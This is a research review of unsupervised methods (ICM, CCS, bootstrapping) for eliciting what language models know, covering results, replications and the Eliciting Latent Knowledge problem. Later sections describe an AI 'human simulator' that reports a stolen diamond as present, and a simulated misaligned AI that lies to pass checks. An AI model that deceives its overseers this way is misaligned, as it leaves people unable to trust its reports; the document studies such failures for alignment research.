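In Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a base model labels a set of questions, and the developer trains the model on those labels. Wen and colleagues published the method in June 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026.

### Scoring a set of labels

Wen and colleagues first turn every task into claims that the model can label "True" or "False". In GSM8K, each claim is a proposed solution to a school math problem. In Alpaca, each claim is that one response to a user is more helpful and harmless than another.

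Write D for a set of N claims with their current labels, x_i for one claim and y_i for its label. To score that label, the algorithm puts all the other claims and their labels into the model's prompt, adds x_i at the end, and reads off the probability that the model gives to y_i. The mutual predictability of the whole set is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

P(D) = Σ log p(y_i | x_i, all other labelled claims)

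This works because language models pick up patterns from examples in a prompt. If all the labels follow one idea the model has learned, such as whether the arithmetic is right, the model can infer that idea and confidently predict each label from the others. Random labels follow no pattern, so they score badly.

Labelling every claim "True" also scores well, because the pattern is so easy to continue. Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, I(D), for pairs of labels that contradict each other. Two solutions to the same problem can't both be true if their final answers differ, and nor can "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The combined score is

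U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of mutual predictability and usually starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements about honesty and hacking unit tests, which are automatic checks on whether a program works. A version of their example could use these statements:

1. Lying to users is acceptable.
2. Lying to users is wrong.
3. Hacking the unit tests is acceptable.
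4. Hacking the unit tests is wrong.

Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can 3 and 4. The labels False, True, True, False avoid both contradictions but fit together badly, because a model shown lying labelled as wrong will predict that cheating on tests is wrong too. Wen and colleagues favour False, True, False, True, which scores better.

Reversing every label gives True, False, True, False, which breaks no logical rule either. CCS can't distinguish a labelling from its reverse. ICM usually should, because the model has already learned what "True" and "False" mean and will give a higher probability to labelling "Lying to users is wrong" as true. With ICM, the developer doesn't have to work out which group of answers is the true one, but the model's existing opinions affect the score.

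### Searching for the best labels

With 2,560 claims, the size of two of the training sets, there are far too many possible labellings to try them all. ICM instead uses a search based on simulated annealing, a technique that sometimes accepts a worse result early on so that it doesn't get stuck. The search goes as follows:

1. Pick about eight claims, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
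2. Pick another claim, favouring unlabelled ones that are logically related to claims with labels. The search can also return to a labelled claim and correct it.
3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more likely, given the labels so far.
4. Repair any contradictions. For each contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of labels and adopt the best one if it raises U(D).
5. Keep the new set of labels if its score is higher than before. If the score has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep the new set with probability exp(Δ/T), and otherwise go back to the old one.
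6. Return to step 2.

The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61 percent chance of being kept at the first step, but only about a 6 percent chance at the hundredth.

Starting with no labels gave nearly random results because the model had too little context to understand the task, while random labels on every claim often trapped the search in a bad solution. Wen and colleagues chose eight initial labels as a compromise. When they made all the initial labels wrong in a test on TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately.

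The repair step is necessary because the penalty alone left many contradictions in place. This may be because the penalty is small. With α at 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points, about as much as a drop in one label's probability from 0.90 to 0.86. Repairs also make the algorithm more likely to keep a correct new label that contradicts several wrong ones, because it can change the old labels before deciding whether to keep the new one.

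All the labelled claims have to fit in the prompt, so this version of ICM doesn't work with long texts. For larger datasets, Wen and colleagues split the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one part, and used it to relabel the remaining part.

### Results on benchmarks

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Llama 3.1 models trained on different labels. Each GPT-4o label is the majority vote of ten answers from GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model already trained on a great deal of human feedback.

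| | ICM | Golden labels | Crowdsourced human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 81.9 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Author gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | 77.0 |

ICM scored within about a point of golden labels in every comparison the table allows. Wen and colleagues thought this was too good to be true, so they reran the experiment using a file with no labels, and one of them replicated the findings using separate code and a different model.

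ICM did better than human labels on Alpaca, but each of those training labels came from only one person, whereas the golden labels in the test came from a majority of four. The result therefore doesn't show that ICM beats careful human judgement.

The models might also have done well because they tolerate some wrong labels. To check this, Wen and colleagues added random errors to other labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models that learned from these labels did substantially worse. Mahbub, Pei and Feng found the same when they used ICM to predict the opinions of different countries and political groups (*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, 2026). On two sets of survey questions, predictions were about eight points more accurate with ICM's labels than with equally accurate labels that fitted together less well.

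Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, errors in the labels probably reflect that understanding too, so a developer can't expect them to cancel out as random errors might.

### The author-gender test

People can judge school mathematics and common misconceptions fairly well, so those benchmarks don't test the main purpose of the method. The task with pairs of blog posts tested it directly, since the five annotators got only 60 percent right. ICM used no labels and only one rule, that the two posts in a pair can't both be the man's. It reached about 80 percent accuracy, within a percentage point of the result with golden labels.

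The annotators were native speakers with extensive experience in reading and writing. On the 48 pairs they labelled for training, they were right only 53.8 percent of the time, which helps explain why a model learned so little from their labels. Their 60 percent accuracy was measured on 100 test pairs, so it has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is too small to explain the gap between them and ICM.

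This is good evidence that a method without labels can do better than human evaluators on at least one task, although the clues presumably came from patterns in human writing. It is weaker evidence for ICM in particular. In a follow-up in January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked the base model which post the man had written, without giving it any examples. It was right about 75 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 65 percent that Wen and colleagues had reported. With golden labels in the prompt, the follow-up reached about 78 percent. The model was therefore well ahead of the annotators before ICM was applied, and ICM had only about 3 points left to gain. Shrivastava and colleagues aren't sure why their figures differ from the earlier ones, but suspect the prompt format.

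### A preference the model could not guess

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance.

The failure is unsurprising, since nothing in the task revealed the preference. The search still produced a complete set of labels, presumably based on a more common idea of a good poem.

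### Training an assistant

In the 2025 version of the paper, Wen and colleagues used ICM to train a chat assistant. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, labelled 6,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 pairs, and then trained a final reward model. The final model scored 75.0 percent on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 72.2 percent for a reward model trained on human labels.

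They then trained two assistants from the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one with each reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60 percent of comparisons with the human-supervised one. The released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on more data, won 92 percent of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

For the revised paper, Wen and colleagues trained an assistant from the larger Claude 4 Sonnet and scored it with a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus. In 2025, they had used the reward model with which Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These reward models presumably learned at least partly from human ratings. Their scores measure how well an assistant satisfies learned preferences, but they don't show whether its answers are right when people can't tell.

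With Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6 percent on average, but did worse than one trained on 5,000 human labels. On RewardBench's difficult chat and mathematics sections, most of the reward models tested scored close to chance, while the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66 percent.

With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, ICM did slightly better than the same number of human labels. This pattern is surprising, since one might expect the more capable model to need people less. Wen and colleagues argue that an unsupervised method is limited by what the model can already do, and they still expect it to outperform human labels once models are broadly superhuman at the tasks. People could judge the answers in the Claude 4 experiments, so those results don't contradict this prediction,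 but they don't support it either.

### Simpler methods do nearly as well

To find out which parts of ICM matter, Shrivastava and colleagues tested simpler methods that leave out the mutual predictability score. The most important of these was bootstrapping. The model first labeled some claims without any examples. The researchers then put eight of these predictions, four "True" and four "False", into a new prompt as examples, and the model labeled a new batch of claims. They used up to 128 of the new predictions as examples for the final test.

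Each method's score is the share of the performance gap it closed between a model with no examples or training and one that learned from golden labels. The ranges cover GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

| | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping, with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Even random labels closed more than half the gap, probably because the examples show the model what kind of task it is and how to answer. On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example scored within a point of several examples with golden labels. Correct labels mattered more on GSM8K, where accuracy levelled off at about 61 percent with random labels and reached about 68 percent with golden ones.

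Matching golden labels on these benchmarks is therefore not very hard, at least with the 2,000 or so training examples that Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels gained about 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell almost to chance when the model kept training on its own new labels. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size, but their result suggests that with more data, a model learns something new from golden labels, which it can't do through a method that only elicits existing abilities.

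They also found that the original prompts ended with a stray space. Llama models usually treat a space as part of the next word, so after "The capital of France is" and a space, they tend to continue with a number instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved results slightly when the prompt had no examples, and more when it had randomly labelled ones. The space made the baselines look worse than they should have, though it may have lowered ICM's results too.

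### Leaked answers on TruthfulQA

A more serious problem with the TruthfulQA result is that, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule in the experiments came from the golden labels. Two answers to a question had to receive the same label if their golden labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. In Wen and colleagues' description, the rule is that two different answers to a question can't both be correct.

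One question is about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The proposed answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same golden label, so the algorithm has to mark all four true or all four false. Since they can't all be true, a model could label all four correctly without knowing anything about European cities.

This may have inflated ICM's 90.9 percent accuracy on TruthfulQA, and therefore its large lead over CCS. It probably doesn't explain most of the result, since accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules. Still, the method was not fully unsupervised on this benchmark.

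### Attempts to reproduce ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce two of the main results with the official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled 256 claims. On the gender task, it rose to about 65 percent, then fell to 60 percent. A developer without golden labels wouldn't know to stop the search at these peaks.

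The ICM researchers confirmed that the settings matched those in their paper, so a difference in settings does not explain the problems. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues that they had run into similar problems. Shrivastava and colleagues are not a rival group, since they did the work partly through an Anthropic fellowship and one of them, Fabien Roger, is also an author of the revised ICM paper.

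The amount of compute required makes replication harder. The first version of the paper reported roughly two to four passes through the model per claim, but the revised version gives the same figures as iterations. Each iteration needs a pass for every claim that already has a label, which for 256 claims averages at least 128 passes per claim. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end processors to label 256 claims, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

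Wen and colleagues don't appear to have publicly explained the failed reproductions. In comments under their announcement, a mentor of the follow-up project reported growing doubts that ICM's results depend on mutual predictability. Another commenter replicating ICM gave more credit to consistency and to the words that describe each task, such as "truthfulness". Jiaxin Wen, the first author, maintains in a separate discussion that unsupervised elicitation can scale to superhuman tasks. He also suggests training models on superhuman tasks that have known answers, such as predicting research results.

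Other teams did get good results with ICM. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied it to 2,024 everyday moral judgements. With each of four models, its labels matched the crowd's verdict at least 81 percent of the time. ICM did better on common-sense morality than on utilitarian questions, where Mistral-7B improved only from 49 to 60 percent. The researchers think weighing consequences is harder for models, but some of these questions may just be close calls, such as which of two afternoons with a younger brother was more pleasant.

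Mahbub and colleagues (including Shi Feng, one of the original ICM researchers) found that Llama 3.1 70B predicted groups' opinions about as well with ICM's labels as with golden labels. On questions about national opinion, it scored 71.7 percent with ICM's labels and 71.2 percent with golden ones. The much smaller OLMo-3-7B did worse with ICM's labels than with no examples on three of four datasets. The researchers ran the search from several random starting points and kept the set of labels with the highest score, which may have protected the results from bad runs.

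These results make it less likely that ICM works only for the researchers who invented it. But the correct answers in both studies were mostly what people think, and a model trained on human writing should be good at predicting that. Bootstrapping was also among the methods that did worse in Canavan and colleagues' tests with distracting features.

### Where the information comes from

If bootstrapping works about as well as ICM, the mutual predictability score may seem unnecessary. Yet bootstrapping also predicts new labels from earlier ones, so it may increase mutual predictability without ever calculating it. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, develop this idea mathematically. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability:

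log p(y₁ | x₁) + log p(y₂ | x₂, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x₃, y₁, y₂) + …

Here the model predicts each answer from the ones before it, while ICM predicts each from all the others. Qiu and colleagues show that simple bootstrapping approximately maximises this quantity, and that ICM maximises a closely related one.

They conclude that the supervision comes from pretraining. The model has already learned which answers tend to go together, and the search makes use of that. Their main proof concerns a developer who has N correct labels and many more questions without any. The developer looks for the set of answers that maximises

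(share of the N labels matched) − √[(−2 log₂ P + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole set, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. Improbable sets of answers receive a larger penalty. Qiu and colleagues prove that the guarantee on accuracy is strongest when these probabilities come as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers, and argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation available.

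The penalty grows as N shrinks, so the guarantee is meaningless when there are no labels. ICM was designed for that case, but Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when coherence is enough without labels. Even with some labels, their guarantee is limited by how well the pretrained model estimates which answers are likely to be correct.

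## Does logical consistency single out the truth?

CCS and ICM both search for answers that fit together. True answers fit together, but this identifies them only if no other set of answers does too. Similarly, knowing that a thief is left-handed identifies the thief only if no other suspect is left-handed. How well the two methods work therefore depends on how many other features of a text follow the same logical rules as truth, and on whether a search would find those features before truth.

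### Consistent falsehoods

Philosophers have argued over a version of this problem for over a century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, a coherence theory holds that a statement is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of statements. Its main rival, the correspondence theory, holds that a statement is true if it matches the facts.

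Bertrand Russell objected that more than one set of statements may be coherent. In *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter of his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, he imagined a novelist inventing a past that fits everything we know but never happened. He made the same point in *The Analysis of Mind* about fairy tales, which do not become true by being elaborate and consistent. In the encyclopedia's example, "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with one set of statements, and "Jane Austen died in her bed" coheres with another. Choosing the larger or simpler set may not help, because two sets can be equally large and equally simple.

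Coherence theorists reply that they mean coherence with what people actually believe, and nobody believes the set in which Austen was hanged. A similar defence is available for ICM, because it scores labels using a model trained on human writing. Labels that match nothing in that writing will probably score badly, but this means the result depends on what people have written. The defence doesn't directly apply to CCS, because its loss contains only the negation rule and a preference for confident answers.

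Neither method needs the coherence theory to be correct, because both use coherence as a test of truth, not its definition. Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that coherence could not even be a test if truth were correspondence, since a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might not match reality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Rescher replied that coherence can still be a good but fallible test. Russell also considered it an important test, but only once some truths are already known. The test's usefulness for unsupervised methods depends on how often it fails, which depends on what a model represents.

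### Two theorems about the CCS loss

In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that the CCS loss by itself doesn't favour truth at all. For their first theorem, take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q, whether or not it has anything to do with the right answer. Then define a probe that follows the rule:

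p(x⁺) = h(q)

p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

Putting these values into the two parts of the loss gives

L(consistency) = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

L(confidence) = [min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}]² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because h(q) is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers in the brackets is always 0. The probe's final prediction is

p̃ = ½[h(q) + (1 − (1 − h(q)))] = h(q)

The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answers are simply those of the rule.

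Suppose h(q) is 1 when a question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. "Are snakes mammals?" has 16 letters, so the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0. This answer is wrong, but it is perfectly consistent and confident. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign "Yes" or "No" to 1,000 questions, and all of them have zero loss, including the one that gives every correct answer.

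A real probe never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so its loss is never quite zero. The second theorem covers this case. It shows that for any probe and any set of answers, another probe with the same loss gives those answers. Write f(q) for the first probe's answers and g(q) for the answers we want. The new probe is

p′(x) = p(x) where f(q) = g(q)

p′(x) = 1 − p(x) where f(q) ≠ g(q)

The consistency loss depends only on how far the two probabilities in a pair are from adding up to 1, and subtracting both from 1 doesn't change that distance. The confidence loss needs a small correction, because the original version rewards probabilities near 0 but not probabilities near 1. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version:

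L(confidence) = [min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}]²

In the earlier example about cats, the probe gave "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2. Changing these to 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer but leaves the total corrected loss at 0.02. The theorem doesn't really depend on the correction, since swapping the two probabilities also reverses the answer and leaves the original loss unchanged.

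### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. A CCS probe can only take a weighted sum of a model's activations, and such a sum probably can't pick out whether a question has an even number of letters.

A linear probe can usually fit any set of labels if there are more activations than texts, but a probe that only memorised arbitrary labels would be useless on new questions. The CCS probes of 2022 worked on tasks they had not been trained on, so they must have found something more general. It need not have been a single truth feature, because Farquhar and colleagues note that Fabien Roger had constructed several different probes with both low CCS loss and high accuracy.

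A defender of CCS can accept both theorems, because the negation rule was only part of the original argument. Burns also expected truth to have a simple form in the activations. In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), he argues that deep learning has special structure that researchers can exploit. If so, nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules are excluded because no simple probe can express them, and CCS could select a simply represented truth over the few others that remain.

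This is a reasonable defence, but it makes CCS's success depend on how models represent things and which solutions training favours. Farquhar and colleagues say they know of no theoretical reason to expect either to favour knowledge. The defence fails if a model represents some other feature just as simply and more prominently, so they looked for such cases.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested Chinchilla and two versions of the smaller T5, one of them also trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting data into clusters, and ran each method from 50 random starting points. Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss, but Farquhar and colleagues reported every run to see how reliable the methods were.

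In the first experiment, a random half of a set of prompts about film reviews ended with the added word "Banana", and the other half with "Shed". The unsupervised methods had classified the reviews well from Chinchilla's activations on the original prompts, but with the extra words their accuracy fell to 50 percent, which is chance. PCA and k-means instead sorted the prompts mostly by their last word, and many CCS runs sorted them perfectly by that word.

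CCS can find the extra word because a probe can detect whether a text either says "positive" and ends in "Banana", or says "negative" and ends in "Shed". This combination holds for exactly one half of each contrast pair, so it satisfies the negation rule. A probe for "Banana" alone would break the rule, because both halves end in the same word and would get the same probability. The combination also holds for half of the "positive" texts and half of the "negative" ones, so subtracting the average of each group doesn't remove it.

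Truth is a combination of the same kind. A text is true if it says "positive" and the review is positive, or says "negative" and the review is negative. A stronger subtraction step that removed every such combination would therefore also remove truth.

Chinchilla's activations still separated positive from negative reviews, but less prominently than they separated reviews with the extra word "banana" from those with "shed". On DBpedia, a set of short texts to sort by topic, the right answer was more prominent than the extra word, and PCA and k-means mostly found it. These results fit the view that the methods find the most prominent feature, which is sometimes the truth.

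Random words at the end of a prompt are unlikely in real data, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave her view of the review, chosen at random, and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. One mention of her view was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and the ordinary T5. It took several mentions in the instruction-trained T5, which was also less affected by the random words. That is mildly encouraging, but instruction training normally relies on labelled examples, which these methods are meant to avoid.

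The researchers point out that the probe may have simply detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, without representing her beliefs at all.

Another version of the experiment therefore never stated Alice's view. The prompt showed her sorting texts by topic. She sorted them correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism and avoids the word. The model then saw a text she had not yet sorted. Nearly half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla predicted the wrong answer Alice would give for companies, while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic, although the activations also grouped by Alice's answers. The effect did not appear in the instruction-trained T5.

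In both experiments with Alice, a probe that follows her could be judging the sentences correctly as they are written. In the first, a speaker who copies Alice would think what she thinks. In the second, the texts ended with a sentence about which choice Alice "says", and she does say the wrong one. This would make the experiments weaker evidence that CCS misses truth, but a developer who wanted to know the topic would still get Alice's answer instead, and the loss would not show that this had happened.

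In a fourth experiment, the researchers changed only the instructions, without adding a distracting feature. They tested Chinchilla on TruthfulQA with a plain prompt, with the "Professor Smith" introduction that Laurito and colleagues later used, and with a version of that introduction that kept the instructions but left out the professor. Both longer prompts improved accuracy over the plain one, especially for PCA and k-means. T5 did little better than chance with most prompts, and differences between prompts were less systematic for the other models.

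Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting knowledge shouldn't depend on whether the prompt asks for literal answers. But a prompt might also change what the model computes. If a model checks for common misconceptions only when asked to be careful, even a perfect probe would do worse with the plain prompt. Either way, a developer without labels can't tell which prompt gives the most accurate results.

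### More natural distractions

Canavan and colleagues ran similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B in 2026, with distractions closer to those in real data. They also covered more methods, including bootstrapping and easy-to-hard generalization. In the first test, the model saw two solutions to a GSM8K maths problem, one right and one wrong, and had to judge which was more correct. The researchers picked one of the two at random and changed the prompt in one of three ways:

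| Change | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the chosen solution | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| The chosen solution has extra punctuation | Stayed within 5 points |
| The chosen solution is in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion was the most salient of the three features. Another possible reason is that a professor's opinion, unlike an exclamation mark, is normally evidence about the answer. A model that gives some weight to experts isn't necessarily confusing opinion with truth. It was wrong to do so here only because the professor's opinions were random, which the prompt didn't reveal. Cluster-Norm, the technique for removing distracting features, made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA in this test.

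A second test used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement was labeled as accurate or inaccurate and as left-wing or right-wing, and the two labels were uncorrelated. Every method's answers followed political leaning when the prompt was about political leaning. Nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better than accuracy when the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct.

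This failure is more worrying than the one with bananas because nobody added anything to the statements and the prompt clearly asked for factual accuracy. A model of this size may lack the information needed to tell whether many of the statements are true, which could explain part of the result. But one group of methods followed accuracy more closely than politics using the same model, so the model contained at least some of that information.

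The third test used comments from news sites. The prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, but the answers matched whether it was toxic about as well as whether it was explicit, or better. Only bootstrapping avoided this. Salient features also caused problems when the researchers weren't testing for them. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), their summary of the work, reports that unsupervised methods were poor at spotting malicious computer commands even with balanced data, partly because features such as length stood out.

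These failures occurred even though the probing methods had some help from labels. The researchers used labels to choose the layer on which CCS did best on the unmodified maths problems, and to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true".

### Combining several probes

Even if truth isn't the most salient feature, it might be the second or tenth most salient. Canavan and colleagues therefore tested ensembles, which combine the scores of many probes. Each ensemble used 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions in the activations or the leading directions found by PCA. They weighted the probes in one of two ways.

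The first way uses no labels. The algorithm adds one probe at a time. It gives the probe a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, and otherwise a weight of −1, which reverses its answers. This stops the probes from cancelling one another out, but the weights depend only on agreement, so if most of the probes partly track political leaning, the ensemble may track it too.

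The second way uses labels for an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger. For each probe, the researchers measured how often it scored a random true statement above a random false one. A probe that did so 90 percent of the time got about 20 times the weight of one that did so 60 percent of the time. They hoped that a probe for truth would do better than the others on the easy task, where people know the answers, and would also work on the hard one. They also trained a single probe on both the CCS loss for the hard questions and the correct labels for the easy ones.

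The methods that avoided the political distraction on LIAR were ensembles of PCA probes, but these did not avoid the distraction in the news comments. Canavan and colleagues conclude that ensembles help occasionally but not reliably. On the maths problems with the professor, they also tried scaling the probes to keep prominent directions from dominating the total, but this made the results worse.

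The success on LIAR suggests that truth can be among a model's less salient features, as Burns's argument requires. But researchers knew it was a success only because they had the PolitiFact labels. Using labels for easy examples to choose among probes also relies on easy-to-hard generalization, which Burns had hoped to avoid.

### How many rivals are there?

Burns expected a search for consistency to find only a few truth-like features, so that a few more bits of information would be enough to identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues argue that there could be many more, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and even various superstitions, helps a model predict text on the internet. Neither side has counted such features in a large model.

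They also doubt that adding more logical rules would help. Better rules could eliminate bananas and sheds, but a reasonably consistent person's beliefs will also satisfy most rules that the truth satisfies. This is a conjecture about future methods. It would be wrong if models store their own knowledge differently from the beliefs they attribute to others and researchers found a way to search for that difference.

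The number of rival candidates may matter less than it seems, because known answers could eliminate them quickly. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining candidates, twenty answers would be enough to choose among a million. But known answers cannot separate two candidates that agree on every question people can check. A well-informed person's beliefs may match the truth on nearly all of those questions and differ from it mainly on questions too hard for people to check.

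## Would the method find the truth or human belief?

The most worrying possibility is that an unsupervised method finds a feature that represents what a person would believe instead of what is true. Representing human belief would help a language model predict its training text, since people wrote it. If the method found this feature, its answers would have the same limits as human evaluation.

### The diamond in the vault

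Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem before CCS existed. Their report for the Alignment Research Center, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes a proposed series of actions. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, and under one of them a thief might tamper with the camera and take the diamond. The predicted video would still show a diamond in the vault.

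To predict that video correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering, so it has the information that the diamond is gone. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in words. They train it on simple cases where people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases where people can't.

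Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and reports that. Asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, they would answer as follows:

| | No theft | Obvious theft | Hidden theft |
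|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Yes | No | No |
| Human simulator | Yes | No | Yes |

The training cases come only from the first two columns, where both reporters are always right, so both fit correctly labeled training data equally well. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 2 of every 100 training cases, the direct translator matches 98 percent of the labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all of them.

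Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. Their first theorem applies when evaluators make mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. In that case, any system that does as well as possible on the training objective, even when conditions change, will simulate the evaluators instead of answering honestly.

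In the second theorem, the evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some outside it. If the training method doesn't favor any of the systems that do equally well in training, it may still produce a simulator. This result is weaker than the first because it shows only that honesty isn't guaranteed. Both theorems also assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the difficulty of translating unfamiliar concepts.

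### A simulator inside the language model

The first theorem does not apply to a method without labels, because it has no evaluators whose mistakes it could learn. This is a considerable advantage over training on human feedback. The second problem remains in another form, because if truth and human belief both meet the method's criteria, those criteria do not favor truth. Burns accepts that this is likely to be a problem by default.

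His criteria are that truth should have a simple form and obey logic. Christiano and colleagues had already considered both as ways to rule out the human simulator. A preference for simple reporters should favour the translator, which needs only the meanings of the relevant concepts, over the simulator, which needs a whole model of how people reason. But it may not if the predictor represents a room as a collection of atoms, because working out how many people are in the room could then require a very complicated translation, while simulating a person would be no harder than before.

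One commenter on Burns's essay defended the argument from simplicity, pointing out that a linear probe is much simpler than a procedure for calculating answers that look true. The probe is only a weighted sum of activations, so it can't simulate a person itself, but the language model may already have done so in order to predict human text. The probe would then only have to read the result, which could be as simple as reading the truth.

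Christiano and colleagues also considered comparing a reporter's answers across different situations. If two situations are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a human simulator will report tampering only there, which should look suspicious. But a bad reporter might learn to give answers that pass whatever checks people apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. They admit that their argument is far from conclusive, and that some check might make honesty the easier strategy.

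"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a method that works in the worst case, so it rejects any proposal for which a plausible failure can be imagined. Burns asks what will work on the neural networks that training usually produces, so the report's counterexamples don't refute him.

### Burns's four hypotheses

Burns thinks researchers can probably separate the truth from human belief. His reasoning depends on four hypotheses:

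1. A model consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
2. Researchers can list them all. They could find one with a method like CCS, then look for another that also has a low loss but is not correlated with the first, and so on.
3. One of the features on the list is whether a statement is actually true.
4. Researchers can pick out that feature without using labels.

He would not be troubled even by a list of 1,024 features.

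The search in the second hypothesis would have to use questions on which people do little better than chance, so that truth and human belief are nearly uncorrelated. Suppose instead that people judge 95 percent of the statements correctly, and that half of the statements are true and half are believed. The correlation between truth and human belief is then 0.9, so a search that found human belief first and excluded everything correlated with it would exclude truth as well. The third hypothesis requires the model to have its own beliefs as well as information about what people believe.

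For the fourth, Burns describes a test that he credits to Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher. If two features are left, one for human belief and one for truth, and researchers don't know which is which, they could apply both to questions that only the model can answer. The human-belief feature should give probabilities near 0.5, because a simulated human should be unsure, while the truth feature should give probabilities near 0 or 1. Researchers would keep the feature with probabilities near 0 or 1. They need to know that people can't answer the questions, but they don't need the answers.

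Burns also considers a model that represents what a misaligned AI would say, meaning an AI with goals its developers did not intend. This simulated AI would know as much as the model, so it would be confident too. Burns suggests looking at the statements on which the two remaining features disagree, since those are the ones the misaligned AI would lie about. It might need to keep track of its lies. If so, researchers should find the disagreements easier to predict from the misaligned AI's representations than from the honest ones. He offers this only as a rough sketch, and assumes that the simulated AI is unaware of the test.

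### People who are wrong and confident

Another commenter objected to Barnes's test that a simulated human could be confident in exactly the cases that matter. People who have been deceived or have missed a subtle fact don't answer "I don't know" if they believe they have all the relevant information. If the diamond is gone from the vault but still appears on the screen, the simulated human will be sure that it is there and the direct translator will be equally sure that it is gone, so the test can't distinguish them.

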